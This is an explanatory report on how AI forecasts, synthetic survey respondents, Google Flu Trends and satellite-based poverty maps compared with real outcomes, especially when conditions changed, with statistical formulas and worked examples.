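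Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, examined the upper end of forecasts from a larger group of 28 models, using the game and records of measles in US states from 1928 to 1962. A stated 90th percentile should exceed the outcome 90% of the time. It did so 61% of the time in the longest-range forecasts of game quantities prone to decline, and only 21% of the time in forecasts of measles cases 16 weeks ahead.

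More capable models expressed less confidence by giving wider ranges, and their 90th percentiles were better calibrated. But they scored worse overall than less capable models when forecasting far ahead. For measles, the rank correlation between general capability and forecast quality was +0.64 at two weeks ahead and −0.42 at 16 weeks. More capable models were better at spotting fast growth and projected it further, so their upper estimates could be enormous when the growth stopped.

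In the game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse on the continuous ranked probability score, which Merrill and colleagues used. A test with only yes-or-no questions, like most of those above, would not have detected this. Suppose two models each give an 80% chance of 500 cases, but one puts the remaining 20% on 2,000 cases and the other puts it on 2 million. If the outcome is 500, both get a Brier score of 0.04 on whether cases will exceed 1,000, because both gave that a 20% chance. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, which gives 0.04 × 1,500 = 60 for the first model and 0.04 × 1,999,500 = 79,980 for the second.

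To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public health measure slowed transmission. More capable models forecast these epidemics worse than less capable ones did. When growth was linear before the trend changed, more capable models forecast better, so a sudden change in trend does not by itself explain why they did worse on the epidemics.

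In most of these tests, the models received only unlabelled numbers, whereas a real user would normally say what the numbers measured. Naming the country and start date in a test on COVID-19 reversed the pattern, so more capable models did better. With measles, adding that the figures described a communicable disease weakened the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. But in a test on 12 episodes of hyperinflation, naming the data made no difference, although models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)" but still followed the trend. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

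Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19 and hyperinflation series because their growth pattern was known to have changed, so they can't be used to estimate how often models fail this way in use. The measles records cover every usable season, but measles outbreaks normally peak and decline, so the downturn is a break from the recent trend rather than an entirely new regime.

### Why confidence about rare events is hard to check

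Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to each of many events, while the true rate is 2%. The usual formula for the number of forecasts needed to detect the error is

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the stated rate and p₁ the true one. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real error at 80%. With rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 980, so a researcher needs about 1,000 resolved forecasts to tell roughly ten events from roughly twenty. The forecasts also have to be independent. A thousand forecasts about the effects of one recession would count for far fewer.

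Larger errors can be detected with fewer forecasts. In Nel's test, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 events a chance below 10%. Its forecasts for them averaged 5.4%, so about two should have happened, but seven did. If the forecasts had been right, the chance of seven or more would have been below 1%. This is direct evidence that one model, without access to news, was overconfident about unlikely events. In the test with news and prices, forecasts by OpenAI's o3 below 10% or above 90% were almost always right. But that result can't show whether its 1% forecasts should have been 2%, because it groups together all forecasts from 0% to 10%.

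One surprising result is very weak evidence of forecasting skill. CNA reports that Mantic gave Abelardo de la Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election when the consensus was roughly 30%, and that he won. His victory was only a third more likely under Mantic's forecast than under the consensus. The limits that many bots place on their probabilities also remove information about rare events. A bot with a minimum of 2% would give that figure to both a one-in-fifty event and a one-in-ten-thousand event.

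Simulations can produce many examples of rare outcomes. Lee and colleagues propose running the strategy game Freeciv many times from the same starting position, so that researchers can compare a forecast with how often the event occurs. But Freeciv has fixed rules and programmed opponents, so forecasts that are well calibrated in the game may not be in the real world, where people adapt.

Even 1,000 resolved forecasts would not show whether a model's probabilities are good enough to act on. The Brier score penalises a forecast of 1% that should be 2% as much as a forecast of 50% that should be 51%. For someone deciding whether to insure a house against flooding, the first error halves the estimated loss, while the second lowers it by only about 2%.

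## Synthetic survey respondents compared with real surveys

No event reveals the true share of Americans who approve of a president in the way that an election reveals which forecasts were right. The best check on a synthetic poll is usually a survey that asks real people the same questions at about the same time. Such surveys have errors too, but a good random sample of several thousand people is normally within a few points of the true figure, so gaps of 10 or 20 points must come mainly from the model.

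### From a profile to an estimate

In the simplest kind of synthetic poll, each respondent is only a short description, such as a white, college-educated woman in Utah who earns $70,000 a year. According to Silver Bulletin, election forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, the pollster asks a few thousand of these respondents the question and counts the answers.

Pew Research Center gave its model much more information. Each digital twin's prompt included the panel member's age, education, income, county, religious attendance, ideology and votes in 2022 and 2024, plus 71 items from a political survey the same person took in 2025. GPT-5.1 then wrote an "expert reflection" for each person, containing observations a social scientist might draw from the profile. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the questionnaire one question at a time, in the order the real person had seen. Pew added each answer to the prompt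 to help keep later answers consistent with it.

The last step is weighting, as in a real survey. Groups that are too small in the sample count for more, and groups that are too large count for less. If wᵢ is the weight of twin i, and yᵢ is 1 if that twin approves of the president and 0 if not, estimated approval is

Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Weighting can correct the mix of people in a sample but not their answers. If the digital twins of Republicans approve more often than real Republicans do, giving Republicans their correct share of the sample won't fix that error.

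Pew acknowledges that asking the model directly for national percentages is generally more accurate than using twins, but it chose twins because they show which groups and questions a model gets wrong. Its results may therefore understate how close a synthetic poll can get to the overall figures.

Synthetic respondents appeal largely because they are cheap. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to produce 60,360 synthetic interviews for about $604, or one cent each. Asking for all of a synthetic respondent's answers in a single request halved the cost, and the results were at least as close to the real survey.

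### An early success and an early warning

Interest in the method grew after Argyle and colleagues (2023) tested a language model using the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They gave the model descriptions of thousands of participants and asked how each had voted. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the model's answers matched the actual votes 90% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most Americans vote for the party they identify with. The model's training data may also have included information about the elections, and Verasight points out that such a test can't separate skill from memory.

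Early supporters expected synthetic respondents to work on new topics too. Harvard's Ash Center reported fairly good results with an early version of the model behind ChatGPT and argued that the approach could "generalize to new scenarios and survey topics".

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about synthetic respondents. According to Verasight's summary, they found that synthetic answers varied far less than real people's and that the same prompt gave different results over three months. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) say that the study's synthetic averages were often accurate, but the links between people's characteristics and their opinions were not. They add that later research has generally cited the study as an example of how well language models reproduce overall opinion.

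A synthetic sample can match the average of a real survey and still be seriously wrong about people's opinions. If half of a population rates a policy 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5, the average is 3. A synthetic sample in which everyone answers 3 has the same average, but it shows agreement where the population is evenly divided.

By 2025, even some averages from synthetic respondents looked inaccurate. In Verasight's first test, quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), errors on Trump's approval and on which party people wanted in Congress ranged from 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. For Black respondents, the error on disapproval of Trump reached 15 points.

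### Pew's three surveys

In 2026, Pew Research Center repeated three of its surveys from that year with synthetic twins of people who had taken them. The twins represented 6,700 respondents from the January survey, 3,398 from the March survey and 4,981 from the April survey. Pew reports that across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. On about 28% of the questions, the average difference was more than 15 points.

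A question can add to this average even when its headline result is right. On abortion, 62% of twins and 60% of people wanted it legal in all or most cases. But only 13% of twins chose "legal in all cases", compared with 23% of people, and none chose "illegal in all cases", compared with 11% of people. The average error across the four answers was 10.5 points.

Errors were generally larger for separate groups than for the public as a whole. The average error was 16 percentage points for Republicans and 15 for Black adults, according to Pew Research Center. Stereotypes seem to have caused some of the largest errors. For example, 97% of synthetic Hispanic respondents were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 42% of real Hispanic adults.

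### Questions about recent events

Several questions were about events that were only weeks or months old. The table shows Pew Research Center's figures for the percentage of real people and of their twins who gave each answer. Republicans and Democrats include independents who lean towards each party.

| Answer | All people | All twins | Republicans | Republican twins | Democrats | Democratic twins |
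|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance (January) | 37 | 46 | 72 | 88 | 6 | 7 |
| Approve of Trump's performance (April) | 34 | 46 | 69 | 88 | 5 | 8 |
| Immigration officers may cover their faces | 38 | 17 | 67 | 35 | 11 | 1 |
| Approve of US strikes on Iran | 36 | 48 | 67 | 93 | 9 | 9 |
| US does enough to prevent civilian casualties in Iran | 41 | 51 | 65 | 94 | 19 | 10 |
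| Conflict will leave Iranians worse off | 36 | 55 | 17 | 13 | 56 | 94 |

On approval, the twins did worse than the much simpler method of repeating Pew's latest known figure. Approval was 40% in Pew's previous survey with this question, around October 2025. Repeating the latest figure each time would have missed by 3 points in both January and April, while the twins missed by 9 and 12. Their 46% was closest to the 47% Pew measured at the start of Trump's second term.

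The conflict with Iran began on 28 February 2026, too late for the model's training data to cover it. Where most members of a party held a view, nearly all of their twins held it, whether or not the view favoured the war. This seems to describe the errors better than Pew's conclusion that the twins consistently overstated support for the conflict. Pew's conclusion fits the answers on the strikes and on civilian casualties, but the twins also overstated, by 19 points, the share of people who believe Iranians will end up worse off, which is hardly a sign of support.

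Even that rule fails on face coverings. Two-thirds of Republicans accepted them, but only about a third of their twins did. An analyst who learned from the approval question that Republican twins side with the administration too often, and adjusted for it, would have made the face-covering estimate worse.

The choice of model also mattered. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists 23 questions from the January survey on which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 or both came within 5 points of real opinion, averaged over the possible answers. The list includes the question on face coverings, which Claude missed by 21 points, so GPT-5.1 must have come close. GPT-5.1 is the older model, so more recent training data is an unlikely explanation. A pollster with both results but no real survey could not have known which was accurate.

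Data centers had also become a political issue, and Pew asked people how much they had heard about them. A quarter answered "a lot", about half "a little" and a quarter "nothing at all". Among the twins, 94% answered "a little", 3% "a lot" and 3% "nothing at all".

### The same error on long-running questions

Novelty alone doesn't explain the twins' errors, although these examples suggest that twins fail when events overtake the training data. More than 120 of the questions had appeared in earlier Pew surveys, and the average error on them was 12 points, no matter how much opinion had changed since Pew first asked. The average over all questions was the same, so the error on the remaining questions can't have been much larger.

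This comparison does not rule out an effect of novelty. Presidential approval is one of the repeated questions, and its correct answer had changed since the model's training. Opinion on a question can also change a lot over the decades that Pew has asked it, then stay the same after the knowledge cutoff. A cleaner test would group the questions by how much opinion had changed since the cutoff.

Still, the twins made large errors on questions that hardly depend on the news. According to Pew Research Center, 69% of twins reported sleeping five to six hours a night, compared with 39% of people, and 77% reported trouble falling asleep on "some days", compared with 36%. 1% of twins reported having visited ten or more foreign countries, compared with 13% of people. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, which compares model answers with those of 2,000 US adults,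 also reports failures on both political and non-political questions.

A likely cause is that each twin tends to give the most probable answer for its profile, so twins give rare answers less often than people do. Among Republicans, for instance, the most common view of Israel was "somewhat favorable", which 38% of people and 77% of twins chose. In the real surveys every answer was chosen by someone, but 47% of Pew's questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. The effect resembles shrinkage, but it can push a result towards an extreme as well as towards the middle. For example, all of the twins but only 62% of people said that China's influence had been growing.

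If this is the cause, using the model's probabilities instead of one answer per twin should help. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 14 models that return a probability for every point on a rating scale, and compared the results with a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their work. Averaged over respondents, the full probabilities came much closer to the real spread of answers than the rounded answers did. But the probabilities predicted individual answers poorly. All 14 models did worse than a forecast that ignored the person's profile and used the frequencies of other people's answers.

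### How certain the twins were

When an opinion question offered "not sure" as an answer, 16% of people but only 4% of synthetic twins chose it, according to Pew Research Center. Pew had told the AI model that it was realistic for a person not to know about some topics.

The twins also outperformed people on 13 factual questions, answering about 80% correctly, compared with about half for people. For example, 98% of twins but only 52% of people correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press. When a twin did simulate not knowing the answer, it almost always chose "not sure" instead of a wrong answer. A synthetic survey would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many people hold a false belief.

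An ordinary poll also expresses confidence through its margin of error. The usual formula for a percentage p and a sample of n people is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Ignoring the weights, the standard formula gives a margin of error of 1.4 points for the 46% approval among Pew's 4,981 synthetic twins in April, but the actual error was 12 points. With 50,000 twins, the margin would be 0.4 points and the error would probably still be about 12. 50+1 (2026), a website that averages polls, explains that extra synthetic respondents are only more draws from the same model and add no information about the public. The formula depends only on the percentage and the number of respondents, so the margin can't widen to reflect that a question is new or that the model predicts poorly on it.

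The day before the 2024 presidential election, Aaru, a startup that simulates populations with AI agents, showed Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. She lost all four. According to Silver Bulletin, Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink was satisfied because the results were "within margin of error", a term that Silver Bulletin says means nothing for a sample of AI agents. But a few days before the vote, Aaru had given Harris a 50.5% chance of winning, close to the 48.2% from Silver Bulletin's own model, and one election can't show which figure was better.

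### The 2026 midterm elections

Elections allow a true out-of-sample test, and Verasight ran one on 14 competitive US Senate races. For each state, it drew 1,000 voter profiles from a detailed population table that it had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated how likely each voter was to vote for each party. Verasight finalized the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

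| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The errors are in the margin between the two parties, measured against preliminary returns. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more than small ones. Its square equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the misses around that lean. For the synthetic forecasts, 8.3² is about 5.7² + 6.0², and for the polls, 6.4² is about 3.8² + 5.1². Both methods overestimated Republicans, and the larger Republican lean of the synthetic forecasts accounts for most of the difference in squared error. Matching the voters to the 2024 result, a Republican victory, may have contributed to that larger lean.

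Fourteen races are too few for a firm ranking. If the synthetic forecast had missed a single race by 20 points and the polls had missed it by 3, that race alone would account for the entire difference in root-mean-square error. The numbers of winners called correctly, 9 and 10, also differ by only one race. The races are not independent, because a national swing affects all of them at once.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from this result, and it also designed the synthetic method that did worse. But it published its method and finalized the forecasts before anyone knew the results. The comparison was demanding, because an average of several polls is usually more accurate than one poll. A client choosing between a synthetic poll and a single real survey would want to know how those two compare.

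The forecasts got the direction of most differences between groups right but underestimated their size. They erred most on young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Party and past votes reveal the least about these groups, and a campaign would have the most reason to survey them.

Synthetic voters leaned in the other direction in an independent study of the same midterms. In *Polling Without People*, which the American Political Science Association announced in November 2026, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated one week of polling for the House of Representatives. They gave each synthetic voter a biography and memories of important events, and gave some of them news reports as well. Democrats led by 18.7 points in the simulation, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

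Voters built from demographic facts alone had leaned less towards the Democrats, so the extra material moved the estimate in the right direction but much too far. The study compares synthetic voters with polls instead of votes, and Jonaitis and colleagues say it doesn't conclusively establish how well the method predicts. Together with Verasight's result, it suggests that a synthetic poll's lean depends heavily on how the poll was built, and users can't correct for a lean if they don't know its direction.

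Verasight had earlier tested richer profiles in its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, adding people's voting records, their real answer to a related question and step-by-step reasoning. The added information sometimes made the results less accurate, and Morris and colleagues conclude that more information "does not reliably help".

### Where synthetic answers come closer

Ben Warner, co-founder of the British company Electric Twin, objects that failures by academics don't show that a well-funded commercial system must fail. His company uses different models and prompts to make several predictions for each synthetic respondent, then averages them. He showed Silver Bulletin a comparison in which this method came closer to real answers than a recent academic one. But he said that other data would probably not work better than asking people how they will vote. Independent evidence for the commercial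 systems is scarce because the companies publish few tests. One test that Aaru published with the accounting firm EY did not involve predictions made in advance.

Some published results are more favourable. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models Taiwanese respondents' answers to 28 survey questions and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 14 others. The best model predicted the exact answer 52% of the time, compared with 58% for a random forest trained on about 960 people from the same survey. Ku and colleagues describe the model as reaching roughly 90% of what was achievable.

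That figure overstates the language model's skill, because always giving the most common answer would have been right 46.6% of the time. The language model improved on that simple rule by slightly less than half as much as the random forest did. Its prompt also included the whole population's distribution of answers, which nobody has for a new question until somebody runs a survey. The models did best on questions where party loyalty largely determines the answer, such as which party would do most for welfare (67%). They did worst on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China (23%, against 56% for the random forest).

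Predictions from other kinds of models can also vary too little. In the Taiwanese study, the random forest's predictions had on average only 72% of the real spread, compared with about 85% for those of the two best language models.

Ku and colleagues also review two of the strongest results in the field. Park and colleagues built synthetic respondents from two-hour interviews with real people, and these predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the effects of 70 experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual effects. Neither result is quite what a pollster needs. Two-hour interviews cost far more than a survey, and a model can rank the effects of different messages correctly while being wrong about how many people hold an opinion.

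Lam and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's average answers were moderately close to those of a real survey in Singapore, though its answers again varied too little. The questions were about immigration and ethics, on which opinion probably changes slowly. The real survey took place between 2017 and 2022, so its results may have been in the model's training data.

Newer models may not solve the problem by themselves. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared successive releases of text-generating models in ten product lines. In five lines, the newest release matched real respondents less well than an earlier one, by more than chance would explain. In none was it better by that standard. The comparison used one small survey about work, and the models ran with minimal reasoning.

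### Correcting the twins with real people

Instead of replacing people, a pollster can use a small number of them to measure the twins' error and then subtract it. A random subsample of the panel answers the real questionnaire, and twins answer for everyone. The corrected estimate is

average of all twins + (average of people − average of their twins),

where the part in brackets uses only the subsample. Take Pew's January figures as an illustration, and suppose that 500 people answer and that their results match those of the full survey. The people's approval is 37% and that of their twins is 46%, so the twins' error is 9 points, and the corrected estimate is 46 − 9 = 37%.

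The 500 people would have given 37% on their own. What the twins can add is precision. With people alone, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 / 500), or 4.2 points. With the correction and a very large number of twins, it is about

1.96 × √((d − b²) / n),

where n is the number of people in the subsample, d is the share of them whose twin gives a different answer, and b is the average error, here 0.09. If 10% of twins disagree with their person, the margin falls to 2.7 points, and the 500 people are worth about 1,270. If 25% disagree, it is 4.3 points, slightly worse than with no twins at all.

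A large average error can therefore be harmless, as long as the twins are good at predicting how people's answers differ. They probably are for presidential approval, where party determines most answers, but they may not be for many other questions. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a statistical model to their employees' profiles, it forecast individual answers only 1.0% better than a forecast based on the frequencies of other people's answers.

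The people in the subsample must also answer under the new conditions. Suppose the pollster saves money in April by reusing January's correction. The twins again give 46%, so the corrected estimate is 46 − 9 = 37%, the same as in January, but real approval has fallen to 34%. With a fresh subsample in April, the pollster would measure an error of 12 points and get 46 − 12 = 34%.

A correction for one question also can't be used for another. Subtracting the 9 points from the twins' 17% on face coverings would give 8%, even further from the real 38%. Each new question needs its own human answers, which limits how much money the method can save.

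Adding synthetic respondents to real ones is a much weaker procedure. In March 2026, the Public Sentiment Institute, a small US pollster, added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people. If 37% of the people and 46% of the agents approved, the mixed sample would show 39% approval. The agents' error stays in the result and shrinks only with their share of the sample. The extra respondents would also make the margin of error look smaller. Silver Bulletin reports that even Electric Twin's co-founder did not think this approach particularly defensible.

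### Simulated findings in the news

On 19 March 2026, Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses on maternal health. The finding came from a simulation that Aaru ran for Heartland Forward, a nonprofit in Arkansas. According to Silver Bulletin, the story did not at first mention that the "people" were language models. The corrected version, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), calls Aaru "an AI simulation research firm" and has an editor's note about the change. It still says the findings show what a majority of people trust.

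Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) made the mistake easy. It reports that 88% of "Americans" see maternal mortality as a serious problem and gives most other figures to a tenth of a point. A section at the end explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals, and claims that this approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias. The poll put trust at 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses. If its errors were anything like the 12-point average in Pew's test, these figures could not show whether a majority trusts either group.

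On 31 March, a local Axios story, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026), repeated the 88% as a finding about Americans and did not mention the simulation. Journalists therefore passed on a simulated result as a measured one. The figure may still be correct, and without a real survey on the same questions, the case does not prove overreliance.

Organisations that average polls reacted more cautiously. In response to the Axios story, 50+1 announced that it would exclude every poll with AI-generated respondents, even those that also include real people. Averaging works because pollsters make partly different mistakes, but synthetic polls tend to share mistakes since they draw on similar models and texts. 50+1 also fears a loop in which synthetic polls are based on published polls that themselves contain synthetic answers. It cites a 2026 study in which every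 model tested overestimated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris in 2024.

In April, Silver Bulletin wrote that the Public Sentiment Institute's mixed poll "obviously doesn't meet Silver Bulletin standards", though it already excluded all of that pollster's work as amateur. Silver Bulletin's previously published rules bar polls whose figures come from blending or smoothing data with a statistical model, but don't mention AI respondents. Silver objects that a model can estimate what a hard-to-reach group probably thinks but will not detect a shift in the group's opinion, so cheaper modelling makes fresh interviews more valuable. Excluding synthetic results keeps them out of the polling averages, but people can still read about a simulation directly in the news.

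## Flu, poverty, conflict and house-price estimates when conditions changed

Synthetic polls are too new to have much of a track record. Older systems have estimated flu, poverty, conflict and house prices for years, and surveys, official statistics or sale prices later showed how far off the estimates were. Most of these systems are simpler than today's language models, but people used their estimates while conditions were changing.

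### Flu estimates from web searches

Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. The official figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects doctors' reports on the share of visits for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. These figures arrive one to two weeks late, while Google's estimate for each week was ready about a day after the week ended.

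To build the model, Google compared 50 million common searches with CDC figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. The model related p, the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, to q, the share of all searches that were on this list:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(q / (1 − q)),

where a and b are constants fitted to past data. If both shares are small and b is close to 1, the estimate is nearly proportional to the share of searches. Should sick people start using the listed searches half as often, the model would report about half as much flu.

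Google's flu model did well in ordinary seasons. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, reports a correlation of 0.906 with official figures up to March 2009. Google had also tested the model on a season left out of the fitting, and it did about as well on that season as on the others. But all of these seasons had only ordinary seasonal flu, so the test couldn't show how the model would do in a pandemic.

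In the spring of 2009, a new flu strain, H1N1, reached the United States outside the usual flu season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten years of Google's estimates with official figures. Its main measure was excess illness, the total number of visits for flu-like illness above the normal baseline over an outbreak. The table shows the national results for the model in use at the time.

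| Outbreak | Official peak (share of visits) | Google's peak | Google's excess illness for every 100 in the official figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3 |
| Autumn 2009 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 74 |
| Winter 2012–13 | 6.1% | 10.6% | 268 |

New York City had its worst outbreak of the decade that spring. Flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

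A model can make an error of this size and still correlate closely with the official figures. If official excess illness in three successive weeks is 1, 4 and 2 points and a model reports 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model's estimates are twenty times too low. Something similar happened in New York City, where Google's estimates rose by only about 0.05 points for each point in the official figures. On Cook and colleagues' own figures, the original model's typical error rose from 0.6 percentage points before the pandemic to 2.3 in the second wave, although its correlation in that wave was 0.916. They nevertheless concluded that the model performed well before and during the pandemic.

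The high correlation with the official figures also probably depended heavily on two weeks of intense media coverage. Cook and colleagues left those weeks out and report a correlation of only 0.29 for the first wave. Olson and colleagues, whose period includes those weeks, found that the estimates accounted for 91% of the week-to-week variation in the official figures.

The model failed mainly because people searched differently. Searches about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, made up nearly half of its search volume. Cook and colleagues found that people made fewer of these searches in 2009 for the same amount of illness. This is a concept shift, because the same volume of searches now meant more flu. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the official figures. Those figures may have shifted too, since people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily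 in the first weeks of the pandemic.

Among the search terms that Google later adopted, the share of searches for names of the disease, such as "influenza a", rose from 3% to 11% in the first wave. Checking the mix of searches might have shown that something was unusual, but not whether the estimate was too high or too low.

In September 2009, Google introduced a new model with about 160 search terms, most of them about flu itself. It was trained on data from the first months of the pandemic that spring. When Olson and colleagues applied it to the same period, it captured 94% of the excess illness, which the old model had almost entirely missed. It also did fairly well in the autumn, on data that was not in its training data. Training on data from after the pandemic began had corrected most of the error, as theory would suggest.

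The new model then made the opposite error and overestimated flu. It rated the winter of 2012–13 as by far the worst in over a decade, although official measures put it roughly level with 2003–04. Olson and colleagues suspect that news coverage changed how people searched. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to the end of August 2013. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* attributes part of the error to Google's changes to its own service. For example, suggesting flu remedies to people who look up flu can increase the number of flu searches even if no one else falls ill. Google never published its list of search terms, so outsiders can't settle the question.

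### Who used the flu estimates

Google's website rated flu activity each week on a scale from "minimal" to "intense", according to Olson and colleagues. A scale like this shows the model's estimate of flu activity but not how uncertain that estimate is.

Other forecasters used Google's flu estimates as data for their own forecasts. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* describes an entry in a forecasting competition that used the estimates in place of CDC figures for the most recent weeks. The forecasters knew of the criticism of Google's system, but relying on it was reasonable because earlier work had found it the most accurate of its kind, and the CDC figures were either missing or likely to change. *Influenza Forecasting with Google Flu Trends* used the estimates to improve forecasts for a single medical centre, and warned that search habits could change again.

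There is less evidence that the errors misled health officials. An outbreak in Queens, New York, had already revealed the new virus in April 2009, and local officials soon noticed that Google's estimates did not match their own data. They could check because Google had built the system for places with good flu surveillance. In a country without such surveillance, the same error might have lasted much longer.

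In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (2019), Kandula and Shaman argue that critics exaggerated the errors in Google's flu estimates. They point out that most earlier studies compared the estimates with final CDC figures, which nobody had when Google made its estimates. The CDC's first figures for a week rest on incomplete reports and have errors too. The average squared error of Google's estimates was 33 times that of these first figures in the 2012–13 season, and 2.5 times in the other five seasons.

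Kandula and Shaman then corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, which used official figures and Google's estimates from the previous three weeks and was updated with new data every week. This cut the average squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, though the original error that season was very large and a fifth of it remained. If Google's estimates have been twice the official figures for three weeks, the correction can roughly halve the next one. This works because official figures from the new conditions arrive within a week or two.

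Other tests of combining the two sources gave mixed results. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* also used a model that kept updating the relation between searches and illness. Adding Google's estimates to past flu levels cut the average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data the model used. In *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting*, adding Google's estimates to the CDC's first figures left the error unchanged in 2011–12, raised it by half in 2012–13 and lowered it slightly in 2013–14. That study used linear models, which may have adapted less well to the change.

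Google closed the service in 2015. *When Google got flu wrong*, *Nature*'s news report on the 2012–13 error, noted that similar methods based on web data were spreading. The service is famous because it failed so visibly. Its failure shows how large an error can get, but not how often such systems fail, because accurate flu estimates rarely make the news.

### Poverty maps from satellites and phones

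Poverty estimates are harder to check than flu estimates because official figures may be years old. A standard household survey costs about $1.5 to 2 million a year for a single country, according to *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review by Tan, Wang and colleagues. Researchers therefore train models on data from surveyed places and use satellite images or phone records to predict wealth elsewhere. Governments and aid organisations have used maps made this way to direct assistance in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

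Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested satellite-based predictions of wealth in ten countries. They trained a model on three-quarters of the regions in each country and compared its predictions for the rest with survey data. The rank correlation, which measures how well the model ranks regions by wealth, was between 0.71 and 0.83 for whole countries. It was 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas and 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas.

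Much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing urban from rural areas. Towns are richer on average and easy to recognise from above, so a model can do well nationally while learning little about which towns are poorer than others. A programme that used the map to pick the poorest fifth of regions would have found 54% to 71% of them nationally and 46% to 65% when restricted to urban areas.

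The errors would also affect who got aid. The models underestimated wealth in towns and overestimated it in the countryside, as shrinkage would. In eight countries, the share of aid going to rural areas would have been 1 to 5 percentage points lower than under a programme based on survey data. In the United States and the Philippines, it would have been 2 to 3 points higher. In both countries, the link between towns and wealth is weaker, and the models probably missed poor people in built-up areas.

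Aiken and colleagues could correct most of this by setting separate cutoffs for urban and rural regions, but only if they already knew which regions were urban. The correction no longer helped when they had to predict that from satellite images too, presumably because the second prediction contained little information that the first had not already used.

Phone records add information that satellites lack. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) combined both for 13,985 small districts in Sri Lanka. The best model found 83% of the poorest quarter, compared with 45% for a ranking by brightness at night. But errors were 10.8% larger in districts that were much richer or poorer than their neighbours, and a fine-grained map ought to reveal places like a poor settlement surrounded by wealthy ones.

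How researchers choose the test cases also affects the results. When Algama and colleagues split the districts at random, neighbours of the test districts were often in the training data, and the share of poor districts the model found rose by 4.1 percentage points. The definition of poverty made a larger difference. The model was trained to predict an index based largely on housing and possessions, which identifies only 17 of the 25 larger areas that were poorest by consumption. Even a model that reproduced the index perfectly would therefore miss nearly a third of those areas.

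### What a guaranteed range covers

A map usually shows one value for each place. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) added a range to each prediction using conformal prediction, which sets the width of each range from the model's errors on cases it did not train on.

Suppose a survey has measured wealth, on a scale from 0 to 100, in 19 neighbourhoods that the model was not trained on. An analyst calculates how far off the model's prediction is for each neighbourhood and sorts the 19 errors from smallest to largest. If the 18th error is 14 points, every new prediction gets a margin of 14 points on either side, so a prediction of 30 becomes a range from 16 to 44.

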